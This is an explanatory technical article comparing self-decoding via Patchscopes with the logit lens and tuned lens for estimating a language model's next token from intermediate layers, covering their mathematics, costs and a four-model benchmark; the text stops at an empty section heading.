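# Self-decoding compared with the logit lens and the tuned lens for estimating a language model's next token from its early layers

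## Three ways to read a next token from an unfinished layer

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or small piece, of a text. It passes the text through a stack of layers, and its prediction comes from the last one. The logit lens, the tuned lens and self-decoding are methods for getting a prediction from an earlier layer. Both lenses convert that layer's internal vector directly into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Self-decoding copies the vector into a second run of the same model, on a prompt that repeats arbitrary words, and uses that run's output as the prediction.

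*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-decoding and reported that, on four models, it recovers the eventual prediction better than the lenses do from layer 10 upward. In the first ten layers, it only tied with the logit lens, and a trained lens did slightly better than both. The value of this comparison depends on what each method computes, and understanding that requires a rough picture of how a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, predicts a word.

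### From text to a next-token distribution

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The splits can be unexpected, as when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table turns each token into a vector (1,600 numbers in that model), and the network then carries one vector per token position up through its layers. The vector at a position after layer $\ell$ is that position's hidden state, $h^\ell$.

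Layers do not replace the hidden state. They add to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard layer as

$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

Attention moves information between positions. In the models discussed here, each position computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of itself and earlier positions, but never later ones. These comparisons produce weights that sum to one, and the position adds the weighted sum of the corresponding value vectors to its own hidden state. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each position separately and often retrieves facts. Because the MLP's output is also added to the hidden state, the state after layer $\ell$ equals the original embedding plus everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have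 contributed. Researchers also call this running total the residual stream.

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which Lincroft and colleagues use as an example and which a model continues with "Paris". The prediction comes from the last position, and that position starts out as the embedding of the word "in". Nothing about towers is in it yet. Attention has to bring over whatever identifies the building, some layer or other has to supply the city, and by the final layer $L$ the vector must have a form that gives "Paris" a high score. The scoring step is the unembedding. It consists of a final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

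$$p^{L} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{L})\big).$$

A token's raw score, or logit, is the dot product of its row in the unembedding matrix with the normalised state, so a token scores high when the state points in the direction of its row. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

### What an early reading is for

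Normally the unembedding runs once per prediction, at the top of the stack. The main reason to want a reading from further down is to learn at which layer the model has settled on its output. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) gives a usable definition. If $\hat v^{\ell}$ is the top token that a decoder reads at layer $\ell$, the settling layer is

$$\ell_{\text{settle}} = \min\{\ell : \hat v^{\ell'} = \hat v^{L}\ \text{for all}\ \ell' \ge \ell\}.$$

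The condition covers all later layers because a token that appears at layer 8, disappears at layer 9 and returns at layer 20 has not settled at layer 8.

Prompts differ a lot on this measure. *Darkness Visible* (2026) lists three cases from a 12-layer model. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" is the top token from the first layer. In another prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the eleventh layer. In a prompt about the speed of light, the unit "second" reaches the top only in the last layer.

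A settling layer depends on both the model and the decoder. If a reading of the Eiffel prompt at layer 5 does not show "Paris", the state may not contain the answer yet, or it may contain the answer in a form that this decoder cannot convert. A decoder that does some computing of its own might also produce "Paris" from a state in which the model had not yet computed it. So when one method reads a prediction five layers earlier than another, we can't tell from the difference in layers alone whether it found something the other missed or added something itself.

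This worry matters less for one practical use, early exit, in which a system stops at an early layer if the reading there is good enough and skips the remaining computation. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) aimed to keep 95% accuracy. They found that converting the early states with a fitted matrix, instead of reading them unchanged, saved a further 7.9% of the layers in GPT-2 and 5.4% in BERT, an older model that fills in masked words.

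### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest decoder treats the unfinished state as if it were the finished one. The blogger nostalgebraist described it in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens:

$$q^{\ell}_{\text{logit}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{\ell})\big).$$

For the Eiffel prompt in a 40-layer model, this means taking the last position's vector after, say, layer 12, skipping layers 13 to 40, and finding which token scores highest. The same method can be used at any position. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" gives "France" first and "Paris" third. That state cannot depend on anything after "Tower", so the association with France is present before the model reads the words that call for a place name.

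On GPT-2, nostalgebraist saw readings that often began as nonsense, became shallow guesses of the right part of speech, and then improved. Given part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the lens completed "aut" as "autoreceptor" in the middle layers and later as "autoregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175", it showed "million" in some layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma. The correct answer was "billion". Other predictions formed more suddenly. When the next word was a second occurrence of "plasma", the lens showed it only in the very last layers, even though the phrase leading up to it repeated earlier text verbatim.

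It is a little surprising that the logit lens works at all, as nostalgebraist noted. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the unembedding would then make no sense of the intermediate ones. Two features of transformers make this less likely. Layers add to a running total, which tends to keep information in the same directions from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These tendencies don't always suffice, and nostalgebraist later found that the lens extracts little from the GPT-Neo models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it also fails on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of those two models, the top token was often just the input token. On the Eiffel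 prompt, the lens would then return "in" at the position where the model has to predict "Paris".

Belrose and colleagues traced the trouble to two causes. The logit lens in effect sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, but those contributions need not average zero, so the state the lens reads may be off by a constant amount. Besides this, the directions that carry information drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects the constant with a vector $b_\ell$ and the drift with a matrix $A_\ell$, and then proceeds exactly as the logit lens does:

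$$q^{\ell}_{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)\big).$$

Every layer gets its own matrix and vector, and the model itself stays frozen. Training looks for the values that minimise, on average over many texts, the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{L}\,\|\,q^{\ell}) = \sum_{v} p^{L}(v)\,\log\frac{p^{L}(v)}{q^{\ell}(v)} .$$

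The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and reaches zero only if the two distributions agree on every token. The target is the model's own output, not the word that comes next in the text, so if a model wrongly placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "Rome" would be the right reading. Training starts from the identity matrix, which is equivalent to the logit lens, and departs from it only where that helps.

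In the running example, the vector from layer 12 goes through $A_{12}$ and $b_{12}$ before the unembedding. The same matrix is used for every prompt. It is also fairly small. At the size of the largest GPT-2, it has about 2.6 million entries, whereas a separately learned unembedding would have about 80 million per layer.

Yom Din and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time, but fitted it differently. They used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix $A$ that minimises the squared distance to the final hidden state, $\sum \lVert A h^{\ell} - h^{L} \rVert^2$. This penalises errors in every coordinate of the final vector, whether or not they would change the prediction. The trained baseline in the *Patchscopes* benchmark is labelled "Tuned Lens", but it is a regression of this kind with a bias vector added, so "least-squares lens" is a more accurate name.

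### Self-decoding

Both lenses skip the layers between $\ell$ and $L$, whereas self-decoding runs them on a different text. It does this by patching, which means taking a hidden state from one run of a model and writing it over a hidden state in another run. Researchers had used patching for some time to find out which states cause an output. Lincroft and colleagues describe the typical experiment, which moves a state from the Eiffel run into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether the answer shifts from "Rome" to "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues turned patching into a way of reading hidden states. In their general framework, Patchscopes, the source prompt is the text that supplies the state and the target prompt is the text that receives it. The experimenter can choose the target prompt, the layer and position to overwrite, and even a different model to receive the state.

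For next-token prediction they chose what they call a token identity prompt, of the form

"tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2; …; tok_k".

Both the tokens and their number, from one to ten, are random. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) give the example "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" in *Patchscopes*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. They expect a model that has picked up the pattern to repeat whatever replaces the question mark. The procedure for the Eiffel prompt and layer 12 is as follows.

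1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in".
2. Keep the hidden state of the last position after layer 12. (The general framework allows a transformation at this point; self-decoding leaves the state as it is.)
3. Run the same model on the identity prompt, up to and including layer 12.
4. Overwrite the last position's state with the one from the Eiffel run, let layers 13 to 40 do their work, and apply the unembedding.

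If $F_{\ell\to L}(h;T)$ stands for what layers $\ell+1$ to $L$ make of a state $h$ at the last position of the identity prompt $T$, the decoder is

$$q^{\ell}_{\text{self}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(F_{\ell\to L}(h^{\ell};T))\big).$$

Self-decoding requires no training. The state doesn't have to overwrite the same layer it came from, but *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) recommends this as a starting point when one model is both source and target. If the target is the final layer, no layers remain to run, so the target prompt has no effect and the method becomes the logit lens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore present the logit lens as a special case of their framework.

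From layer 13 on, the transplanted state can attend to "cat", "135" and "hello", but no longer to "Eiffel" or "Tower". So if the model outputs "Paris", the vector at layer 12 must already have held enough information to determine it, though it need not have held "Paris" itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that the layers after the patch can add information. They claim that the answer is decodable from the state with the help of that further computation. A lens result has a narrower meaning, that the answer can be decoded from the state using only the unembedding and at most one fixed affine map.

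The usual explanation of the identity prompt, that it makes the model repeat a token, is also incomplete. In the prompt's pattern, an arrow follows the last token and the repetition comes after the arrow, but the decoder's estimate is the distribution for the very next token. More likely, a state from the end of the Eiffel prompt is already partway to being a prediction, and a prompt full of unrelated repetitions lets the remaining layers complete that prediction without pulling it towards some other topic.

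A lens reading takes one or two matrix multiplications, while self-decoding at layer $\ell$ requires running another $L-\ell$ layers, in addition to the run on the identity prompt. To read all 40 layers at one position this way, the model has to process 780 additional layers at that position, the equivalent of nearly twenty full passes. That is acceptable for a research measurement, but it would defeat the purpose of early exit, which is to save computation by skipping the later layers.

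### Precision@1 and surprisal

To compare decoders, Ghandeharioun and colleagues use two scores that they took over from Yom Din and colleagues. Both begin with the decoder's top token, $\tilde t = \arg\max_t q^{\ell}(t)$. Precision@1 is the share of examples in which this token is also the model's own final top token:

$$\tilde t = \arg\max_t p^{L}(t).$$

Yom Din and colleagues had defined a family of such scores, Precision@k, which count a success if the decoder's top token is anywhere among the model's $k$ most probable ones. They reported it for $k$ = 1, 5 and 10, and the later benchmark kept only the strictest. Surprisal grades the misses. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's final distribution gives to the decoder's choice,

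$$-\log p^{L}(\tilde t),$$

averaged over the examples, and lower is better.

As an invented example, suppose the model's final output for the Eiffel prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60, "the" 0.20 and "France" 0.05. A decoder that reads "Paris" at layer 12 scores a hit, with a surprisal of 0.51 in natural logarithms. Reading "the" is a miss with a surprisal of 1.61, and reading "France" is a miss with a surprisal of 3.00. Both misses count the same toward precision, and "the" has the lower surprisal, although "France" seems more informative about whether the model has identified the tower's location. Even "Paris" has a surprisal above zero, because the model gives it a probability of only 0.60.

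## Formal analysis: what each decoder computes and what its errors mean

Suppose the logit lens and self-decoding both predict "the" instead of "Paris" from layer 12 of the Eiffel prompt. The errors have different causes. The logit lens stops the computation at layer 12, while self-decoding continues it with attention over a different text. Writing the decoders in one notation shows what each leaves out.

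### The same layers with another context

Of the two terms that a layer adds to the hidden state, only attention reads other positions. Whatever layers $\ell+1$ to $L$ do at the last position therefore depends on two things, the state $h^\ell$ itself and the states of the earlier positions in those layers. Call the latter the context, $C_S$ for the source prompt and $C_T$ for the identity prompt. Let $F_\ell(h;C)$ be the final-layer state that results from $h$ in context $C$, and let $D$ stand for the unembedding followed by softmax. Then

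$$
\begin{aligned}
p^{L} &= D\big(F_\ell(h^\ell;C_S)\big) && \text{(the model)}\\
q^{\ell}_{\text{self}} &= D\big(F_\ell(h^\ell;C_T)\big)\\
q^{\ell}_{\text{logit}} &= D(h^\ell)\\
q^{\ell}_{\text{tuned}} &= D(A_\ell h^\ell+b_\ell).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is exact because earlier positions never attend to the last one. $C_S$ therefore does not depend on $h^\ell$, and one can split the ordinary run at any layer. For the same reason, overwriting the last position of the identity prompt leaves $C_T$ unchanged.

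The overwriting also prevents the original token from affecting the prediction, because the next token is read at the patched position and there are no later tokens. In some other Patchscopes, the original token can still affect the output. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had a model write whole descriptions of a patched entity, later tokens could still attend to the hidden states of the placeholder "x" in the layers below the patch, and some outputs described a variable called x.

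### What a wrong token implies

Let $u_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the last position in the source run, and $\tilde u_k$ what it adds after the patch in the identity run. The two untrained decoders miss the model's final state by

$$h^{L}-h^{\ell}=\sum_{k>\ell}u_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad h^{L}-F_\ell(h^\ell;C_T)=\sum_{k>\ell}(u_k-\tilde u_k).$$

The logit lens omits all of the later updates, while self-decoding gets wrong only the part that depends on the context and the further errors this causes in subsequent layers. For example, a changed update at layer 13 changes the input to layer 14.

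Two different vectors can give the same top token, because the top token depends only on which token leads the others. Before normalisation, the lead of "Paris" over "the" is $(w_{\text{Paris}}-w_{\text{the}})\cdot h$, where $w$ is a token's row in the unembedding matrix. The invented figures below give this lead in three situations where the model's final output is the same.

| Situation | Lead at layer 12 (logit lens) | Change with Eiffel prompt | Model's final lead | Change with identity prompt | Lead in self-decoding |
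|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers can finish without the source text | −2 | +5 | +3 | +4 | +2 |
| Later layers still need the source text | −2 | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Identity prompt interferes | +1 | +2 | +3 | −2 | −1 |

A logit-lens error shows that the later layers changed the ranking. They may have taken information from "Tower", retrieved a fact, or just converted the vector into the form that the unembedding requires. A self-decoding error shows that the later layers still needed the source context, or that the identity prompt interfered with them. Self-decoding can fail where the logit lens succeeds, as the interference case shows, so its advantage in the benchmark doesn't follow from the definitions.

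The tuned lens's matrix and bias in effect estimate the sum of later updates from $h^\ell$ alone. The estimate is wrong when that sum depends on the source context, or when it depends on $h^\ell$ in a way that no single affine map can reproduce. One can't tell from the error alone which of these caused it.

Varying the identity prompt helps distinguish missing context from interference. If "Paris" fails to appear with any of twenty random prompts, producing it probably still required the source text. But interference is still possible, because all identity prompts have the same pattern and could disturb the later layers in the same way.

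Another approach is to keep the source run and damage its context. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, in effect evaluated $F_\ell$ with several such contexts. They gave three 32-layer models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B) 194 questions about capital cities. At a chosen layer, they left the current position alone and replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length. Accuracy stayed normal when they did this in roughly the top 30% of the layers, but fell almost to chance in much lower layers. In a milder version, they froze the earlier tokens, keeping their content but processing them no further. This did little harm from about the halfway point.

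Self-decoding removes the content, so the random vectors are a closer parallel than freezing. Freezing did no harm after about layer 15, but the random vectors did harm until layers 20 to 25. Between those layers, information from the question still seems to have been reaching the last position, so self-decoding should miss some of these capitals there. However, random vectors may do more damage than ordinary words, in which case the source text stops mattering somewhat earlier than these figures suggest.

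The layer after which a model no longer needs the context also varies with the task. On single-digit sums, Llemma-7B, a model tuned for mathematics, needed the earlier tokens in all but the top 10% of its layers. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph, Mistral and Yi never fully recovered from the random vectors. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured correct answers, not agreement with the model's own top token, but their results imply that self-decoding should need a later layer when the next token depends on exact details further back in the text than when it calls for a familiar fact.

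### Limiting cases

If the target prompt is the same as the source prompt, and the state goes back to the layer and position it came from, then $C_T=C_S$ and self-decoding is exact by construction. The documentation of obvs, a software library for running Patchscopes, describes this setting as indistinguishable from a forward pass. Precision would be 100% at every layer, even at the embedding, where the state represents only the word "in". This score would be useless for measuring the state, because the answer comes from the context. A target prompt that resembled the source, such as "The tallest tower in France is in", would also inflate the score, but by less. Random tokens avoid this problem, which is the best argument for using them.

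At the last layer no computation remains, so $F_L(h;C)=h$ in any context. A regression of the final state on itself gives the identity matrix and zero bias. All the decoders then agree with the model, so every precision curve ends at 100%.

The decoders can still differ just below the final layer. Belrose and colleagues describe a variant of the logit lens that nostalgebraist made for the GPT-Neo models, which skips the middle layers but runs the last one. This only partly corrected the readings. Self-decoding instead runs every remaining layer in order, so each layer receives its input from the one directly below it.

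The embedding is the most instructive case. The benchmark's models don't add position information to the embedding, so the vector for "in" is the same in every prompt. Patching it into the identity prompt is equivalent to typing the word there and running the model normally on

"cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; in".

The model might continue the pattern with an arrow, copy "in", or fall back on a common successor such as "the". Whichever it does, it does the same for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "She was born in". No decoder of the embedding can do better than one fixed answer per current token, so its precision has an upper limit of

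$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_v P(v\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the current token and $v$ the model's final top token. A trained lens can move towards this limit by learning common successors. Self-decoding has no way to learn them, and if its answer is an arrow, it will almost always be wrong. This fits the slight lead of the trained lens in the benchmark's first ten layers, though from layer 1 onward the states hold more than the current token.

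A few layers above the embedding, self-decoding may return something meaningful other than the next token. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun took the layer-4 state at "It" in the text "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…" and patched it into a repetition prompt, and the model produced "Patchscopes". This correctly identifies what "It" refers to, but it would be wrong as a prediction of the next word, "helps".

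Researchers can deliberately elicit the current word by using a different target prompt. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) uses the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaces X with the state of a word's last token. The model could regenerate the whole word from at least one layer for most multi-token words, but from no layer for 22.6% of them. In this prompt, the output comes from a position after the patch, and that position must receive the state through attention. In the identity prompt, the output comes from the patched position itself, where the state enters the running total directly. The same state can therefore produce its own word with the repetition prompt and a prediction with the identity prompt.

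### Contained in the state, or computable from it

Suppose the layer-12 state of the Eiffel prompt represents the tower and the fact that a place name comes next, and the MLP in layer 18 supplies "Paris". If that MLP works equally well in the identity prompt, self-decoding outputs "Paris" from the layer-12 state, while the logit lens can't output it before layer 18. The layer-12 state already held all the information from the text needed to produce "Paris", but the model hadn't yet computed the answer.

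Saying that a hidden state "contains" the model's prediction is useful only with a limit on what the decoder may do. A hidden state consists of thousands of numbers and might, in principle, identify the entire preceding text. If it did, anyone with a copy of the model could compute the prediction from it, so in the loosest sense the state would contain the prediction almost as soon as it encoded the text. Self-decoding sets a much looser limit than either lens.

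The same difficulty affects probes, which are classifiers trained to predict some property from hidden states. Barez and colleagues point out that a complex probe may succeed because it computes the property, which would show only that the property can be computed from the state. They recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. Self-decoding is far more complex than any affine probe, since at layer 1 of a 40-layer model it applies 39 layers. Those layers aren't trained on the decoding task, so they can't memorise the benchmark's examples, but they may supply facts they already encode, such as the Eiffel Tower's location.

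Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this danger when they caution that the layers after the patch can add information. Discussing a related experiment on facts about entities, they add that success does not mean that the state encodes the fact explicitly. They are less careful when summarizing the next-token results. They write that early states in most cases "carry the prediction information regardless of their context", which is true only if "carry" means that the model can compute the prediction from them. They also present the experiment as a way to find how early the model has concluded its prediction, but self-decoding tests how early the model can do without the source text.

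In an extreme case, the patched state might contribute nothing to the answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports a possible example, using another kind of Patchscope on questions about invented people's favourite sports and games. The experimenters patched each state into every layer of the decoding model in turn and counted a success if any of the outputs included the answer within 20 tokens. They also gave an instruction-tuned model the same number of attempts without any states. Its scores followed very similar trends across the tasks, including zeros for favourite food and drink, so the Patchscope's successes may reflect how common the answers were in that dataset.

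Next-token self-decoding leaves less room for lucky guesses, because it gets one attempt per layer and has to match a single token out of tens of thousands. Commas and "the" are still easy to guess. A control used in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) would measure how much this matters. It replaces the patched state $h$ with a vector of equal length at a chosen cosine similarity $\alpha$ to it, which one can write as

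$$h_\alpha=\lVert h\rVert\left(\alpha\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;r\right),$$

with $r$ a random unit vector at right angles to $h$. At $\alpha=1$ this is the original state, and at $\alpha=0$ only its length remains. Precision at $\alpha=0$ would show how often the identity prompt produces the right token with no help from the state's direction, and one could subtract this base rate from the scores at each layer.

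### The unfamiliar-state objection

In normal use, a state from the Eiffel prompt never appears at the end of a list of repeated words. Barez and colleagues regard this as a key limitation of Patchscopes. The model was not trained to decode inserted states, and an insertion may push its activations outside their usual range, causing it to distort or lose part of the information.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examine this worry more generally. They tested three common ways of altering hidden states, and all three produced states measurably different from natural ones. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect what the later layers compute. To show how others can mislead, they built a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, with one hidden unit that is inactive on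 every natural input. When they shifted the class-B inputs by the average difference between the classes, the network classified them as A, as the hypothesis predicted. For one of the inputs, however, this happened only because the normally inactive unit had switched on, so the experiment seemed to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses.

This evidence bears on self-decoding only indirectly. The three methods all modify a state, by adding a vector, reconstructing it approximately or exchanging part of it, whereas self-decoding moves a complete, unchanged state between identical layers of the same model. The state is natural, but its combination with $C_T$ is unfamiliar. At the embedding, even the combination is natural, since it corresponds to text that someone could type. At the last layer, no computation remains for the mismatch to affect. The mismatch should therefore cause the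 most error at intermediate layers, where the state already reflects its old context and many layers have yet to process the new one.

The logit lens has a similar problem. As Belrose and colleagues note, an intermediate state may lie outside the range of inputs the unembedding normally receives.

As Grant and colleagues stress, how much the objection matters depends on the claim. It makes misses harder to interpret, because a disturbed model may fail to produce "Paris" from an adequate state. It affects hits less, because a disturbed model is unlikely to produce the right token by accident thousands of times, except where that token is very common. If the claim is only that the later layers can compute the answer, a hit supports it even if they do so in an unusual way. But a hit would be poor evidence that layers 13 to 40 do the same things in the source run. Grant and colleagues also found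 that an altered state could seem harmless in one context and change the output in another, which is a further reason to try several identity prompts.

### What the extra layers cost

To read one position of a 40-layer model, self-decoding runs $39+38+\dots+1=\frac{40\times 39}{2}=780$ extra layers, or 19.5 forward passes. The identity prompt needs only one run, because its context is the same for every patch and the experimenter can store it.

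A lens requires one projection onto the vocabulary per layer, and self-decoding requires these projections too. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers with about 31 million weights each and an unembedding with 80 million, so a single logit-lens reading takes as much computation as two or three layers. At one multiplication per weight, reading layers 1 to 47 at one position takes about 3.8 billion multiplications with the logit lens and 38 billion with self-decoding.

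The burden of this extra computation depends on how many positions one decodes. Running a 40-layer model on a 100-token source prompt takes 4,000 layer evaluations, and self-decoding the last position adds 780. Decoding all 100 positions, to get the grid that logit-lens users often draw, adds 78,000.

The tuned lens takes little compute to apply, but it has to be trained first. Belrose and colleagues trained it for 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens. If we count only passes through the model, self-decoding would use as much compute as this training after about 3.4 million positions in a 40-layer network. Self-decoding therefore takes less compute for an experiment on a few thousand prompts.

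## The benchmark on four models

The case for self-decoding over the lenses is empirical and rests mostly on one experiment. Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected hidden states from four models and decoded each state with self-decoding, the logit lens and the least-squares lens. At every layer, they measured how well the readings agreed with the model's final prediction.

### Models, texts and prompts

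Two of the models, LLaMA2 and Vicuna, have 13 billion parameters each. Meta trained LLaMA2 on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. Vicuna is a chat model made by further training the original LLaMA on 70,000 user-shared conversations. The other two are Pythia, with 12 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, both trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of varied texts. Because LLaMA2 and Vicuna have nearly the same architecture, and Pythia and GPT-J share much of their design as well as their training data, a result that holds for all four models covers only about two model families.

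The benchmark's texts also come from the Pile. Ghandeharioun and colleagues drew 12,000 random samples, using 10,000 to fit the least-squares lens and 2,000 to evaluate the decoders. They cut each text off at a random length, so the position of the decoded state varied. For example, a passage that begins "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and" could end after "Tower", "in" or the comma. Because they did not select texts that test factual knowledge, many of the 2,000 predictions to recover must be commas, word endings and common words such as "the", and few will be factual answers like "Paris".

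Fitting and testing the least-squares lens on the same collection, the Pile, gives it an advantage over self-decoding, which is not fitted to the Pile. But 10,000 examples are few for fitting the 26 million entries of LLaMA2's matrix, so the least-squares lens is probably weaker than a tuned lens trained in the usual way.

It is also slightly unclear which part of the Pile the samples come from, because the paper's main text refers to the evaluation set and the appendix only to random samples. If some came from the training portion, Pythia and GPT-J may have been trained on them, which could make their predictions more confident. This would not obviously favour one decoder, since the benchmark scores all of them against the model's own output. The ranking was also the same on LLaMA2 and Vicuna.

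The experimenters say they randomly chose the identity prompt's tokens for all the models together, so the main results seem to come from a single such prompt. How much this matters depends on how sensitive self-decoding is to the choice of tokens, which they tested separately.

### Results by depth

From layer 10 upward, self-decoding had higher precision and lower surprisal than both lenses in all four models. The lead was largest in layers 18 to 22, where Ghandeharioun and colleagues report a gain of "up to 98%". In the first ten layers, all the decoders did badly, with self-decoding about level with the logit lens and the least-squares lens slightly ahead. They suggest that the least-squares lens may have done better because of its training. They publish the results as curves without a table of values, and the 98% is the only figure in the text for the size of the lead.

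The two ranges overlap at layer 10. The paper numbers layers from 1, so layer 10 is both the last of the first ten and the first layer of the range in which self-decoding does better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues place the change at "after ~10" in their conference slides, so the boundary is probably best treated as approximate.

With 2,000 test cases, a precision near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Near 10%, the margin is about 1.3 points. Differences between decoders are usually a little more certain, because all decoders are tested on the same cases. A large lead in the middle layers therefore can't be sampling noise. The trained lens's slight lead in the first ten layers could be noise in any one layer. It is less likely to be noise if it recurs in several layers of the four models, although neighbouring layers don't provide independent evidence,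 because they process the same texts.

The same layer number means different things in these models, because they have different numbers of layers.

| Model | Layers | Depth at layer 10 | Layers still to run from there | Depth at layers 18–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 13B | 40 | 25% | 30 | 45–55% |
| Vicuna 13B | 40 | 25% | 30 | 45–55% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 28% | 26 | 50–61% |
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 36% | 18 | 64–79% |

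So the advantage begins a quarter of the way through the two largest models and more than a third of the way through GPT-J. If the crossover scaled with depth, it would come around layer 7 in GPT-J. Instead, it comes near layer 10 in every model, which might mean that gathering information from the text takes a roughly fixed number of layers. But four models and an approximate boundary are too little evidence to establish this.

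Self-decoding's lead over the logit lens was bound to peak somewhere in the middle, because it is close to zero in the first ten layers and must return to zero at the last layer, where every decoder agrees with the model. What we learn from the experiment is how high the peak is and roughly where it occurs, which is about halfway up in the 40-layer models.

### What the 98% refers to

Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not say what the 98% is a percentage of, or which of the two scores it describes. It is very unlikely to mean percentage points of precision, because self-decoding would then have to be right in at least 1,960 of the 2,000 cases at a layer where a lens was right in at most 40. Near-perfect precision halfway up the network would also fit badly with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments, in which 32-layer models still performed worse when random vectors replaced the earlier tokens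 at that depth.

A 98% reduction in surprisal is even less plausible. Even a perfect decoder has some surprisal. If this minimum averaged 0.5 nats, a lens would need an average surprisal of at least 25 nats for self-decoding to cut it by 98%. That corresponds to choosing tokens to which the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 70 billion.

That leaves a relative gain in precision, which means that self-decoding nearly doubled the score of a lens. For instance, if the lens matched the model in 30% of cases, self-decoding matched it in about 59%. We can also work out a limit. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so a relative gain of 98% is possible only where the lens scores at most

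$$\frac{1}{1.98}\approx 50.5\%.$$

So in the layer with the largest gain, at least one lens was wrong about half the time or more. We can't tell from the percentage exactly how often, because an improvement in accuracy from 5% to 9.9% would also be a 98% gain.

The reported gain is an "up to" figure, so it comes from the most favourable layer in the most favourable model, and it may be measured against the weaker of the two lenses at that point. The typical gain over the least-squares lens from layer 10 upward could be much smaller. The result does support the ranking, which was the same in every model throughout that range.

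### Are these early layers?

The paper concludes that, in most cases, the hidden states of early layers carry the prediction regardless of context. Its next paragraph reports that all methods do badly in the first ten layers. Both statements can be right only if "early" starts at about layer 10, which is 25% to 36% of the way through the model's layers.

Elsewhere, the researchers describe the same result differently. In the slides, Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that every method does worse in "early layers" and that the identity prompt is substantially better in "later layers". In their blog post, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun call the prompt effective even in the "early- to mid-layers" and say it outperforms both lenses from layer 10 onward. The blog's wording fits the 40-layer models, where the advantage begins at 25% of the depth and peaks near 50%. It fits GPT-J less well, because layer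 10 is already past the first third of that model and layers 18 to 22 are well into the second half.

The ranking does not support the claim "in most cases." That claim requires precision above 50%, but a decoder can be twice as accurate as a lens and still be wrong most of the time. This is a real possibility at layer 10, where self-decoding has only just begun to outperform the other decoders, which were all doing badly a layer or two earlier.

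Ghandeharioun and colleagues include a table rating each method's robustness across layers, in which they give the identity prompt two ticks, the tuned lens one tick and the logit lens a cross. On their project page, they also describe Patchscopes as more robust across layers at next-token prediction, but immediately specify layer 10 onwards. The rating is fair for the upper three quarters of LLaMA2, but in the first ten layers the identity prompt does no better than the logit lens.

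The paper's abstract claims more broadly that a Patchscope can mitigate the failure of earlier methods in early layers. The best support for this claim comes from a different experiment, in which Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched names into a prompt that elicits descriptions. They used 200 popular and 200 obscure names and read the first ten layers of Vicuna. At layers 1 and 2, the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" led the model to describe a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4, the model described a royal title, and at layer 6 it named Diana. Across all the names, the similarity between the model's descriptions and Wikipedia's increased over the first five layers and then slowly declined.

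So self-decoding can extract some information from the first ten layers, at least with a different target prompt. The example also fits the researchers' explanation for the poor next-token scores, which is that the model combines the input tokens and resolves what they refer to in these layers. At layer 1, the state of "Wales" may not yet reflect that the text is about a person, and no decoder can be expected to predict the next word reliably from that. But the description experiment is easier in one respect, because its source prompts were bare names of a few tokens, while a random passage from the Pile usually has far more context to combine.

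### Changing the identity prompt

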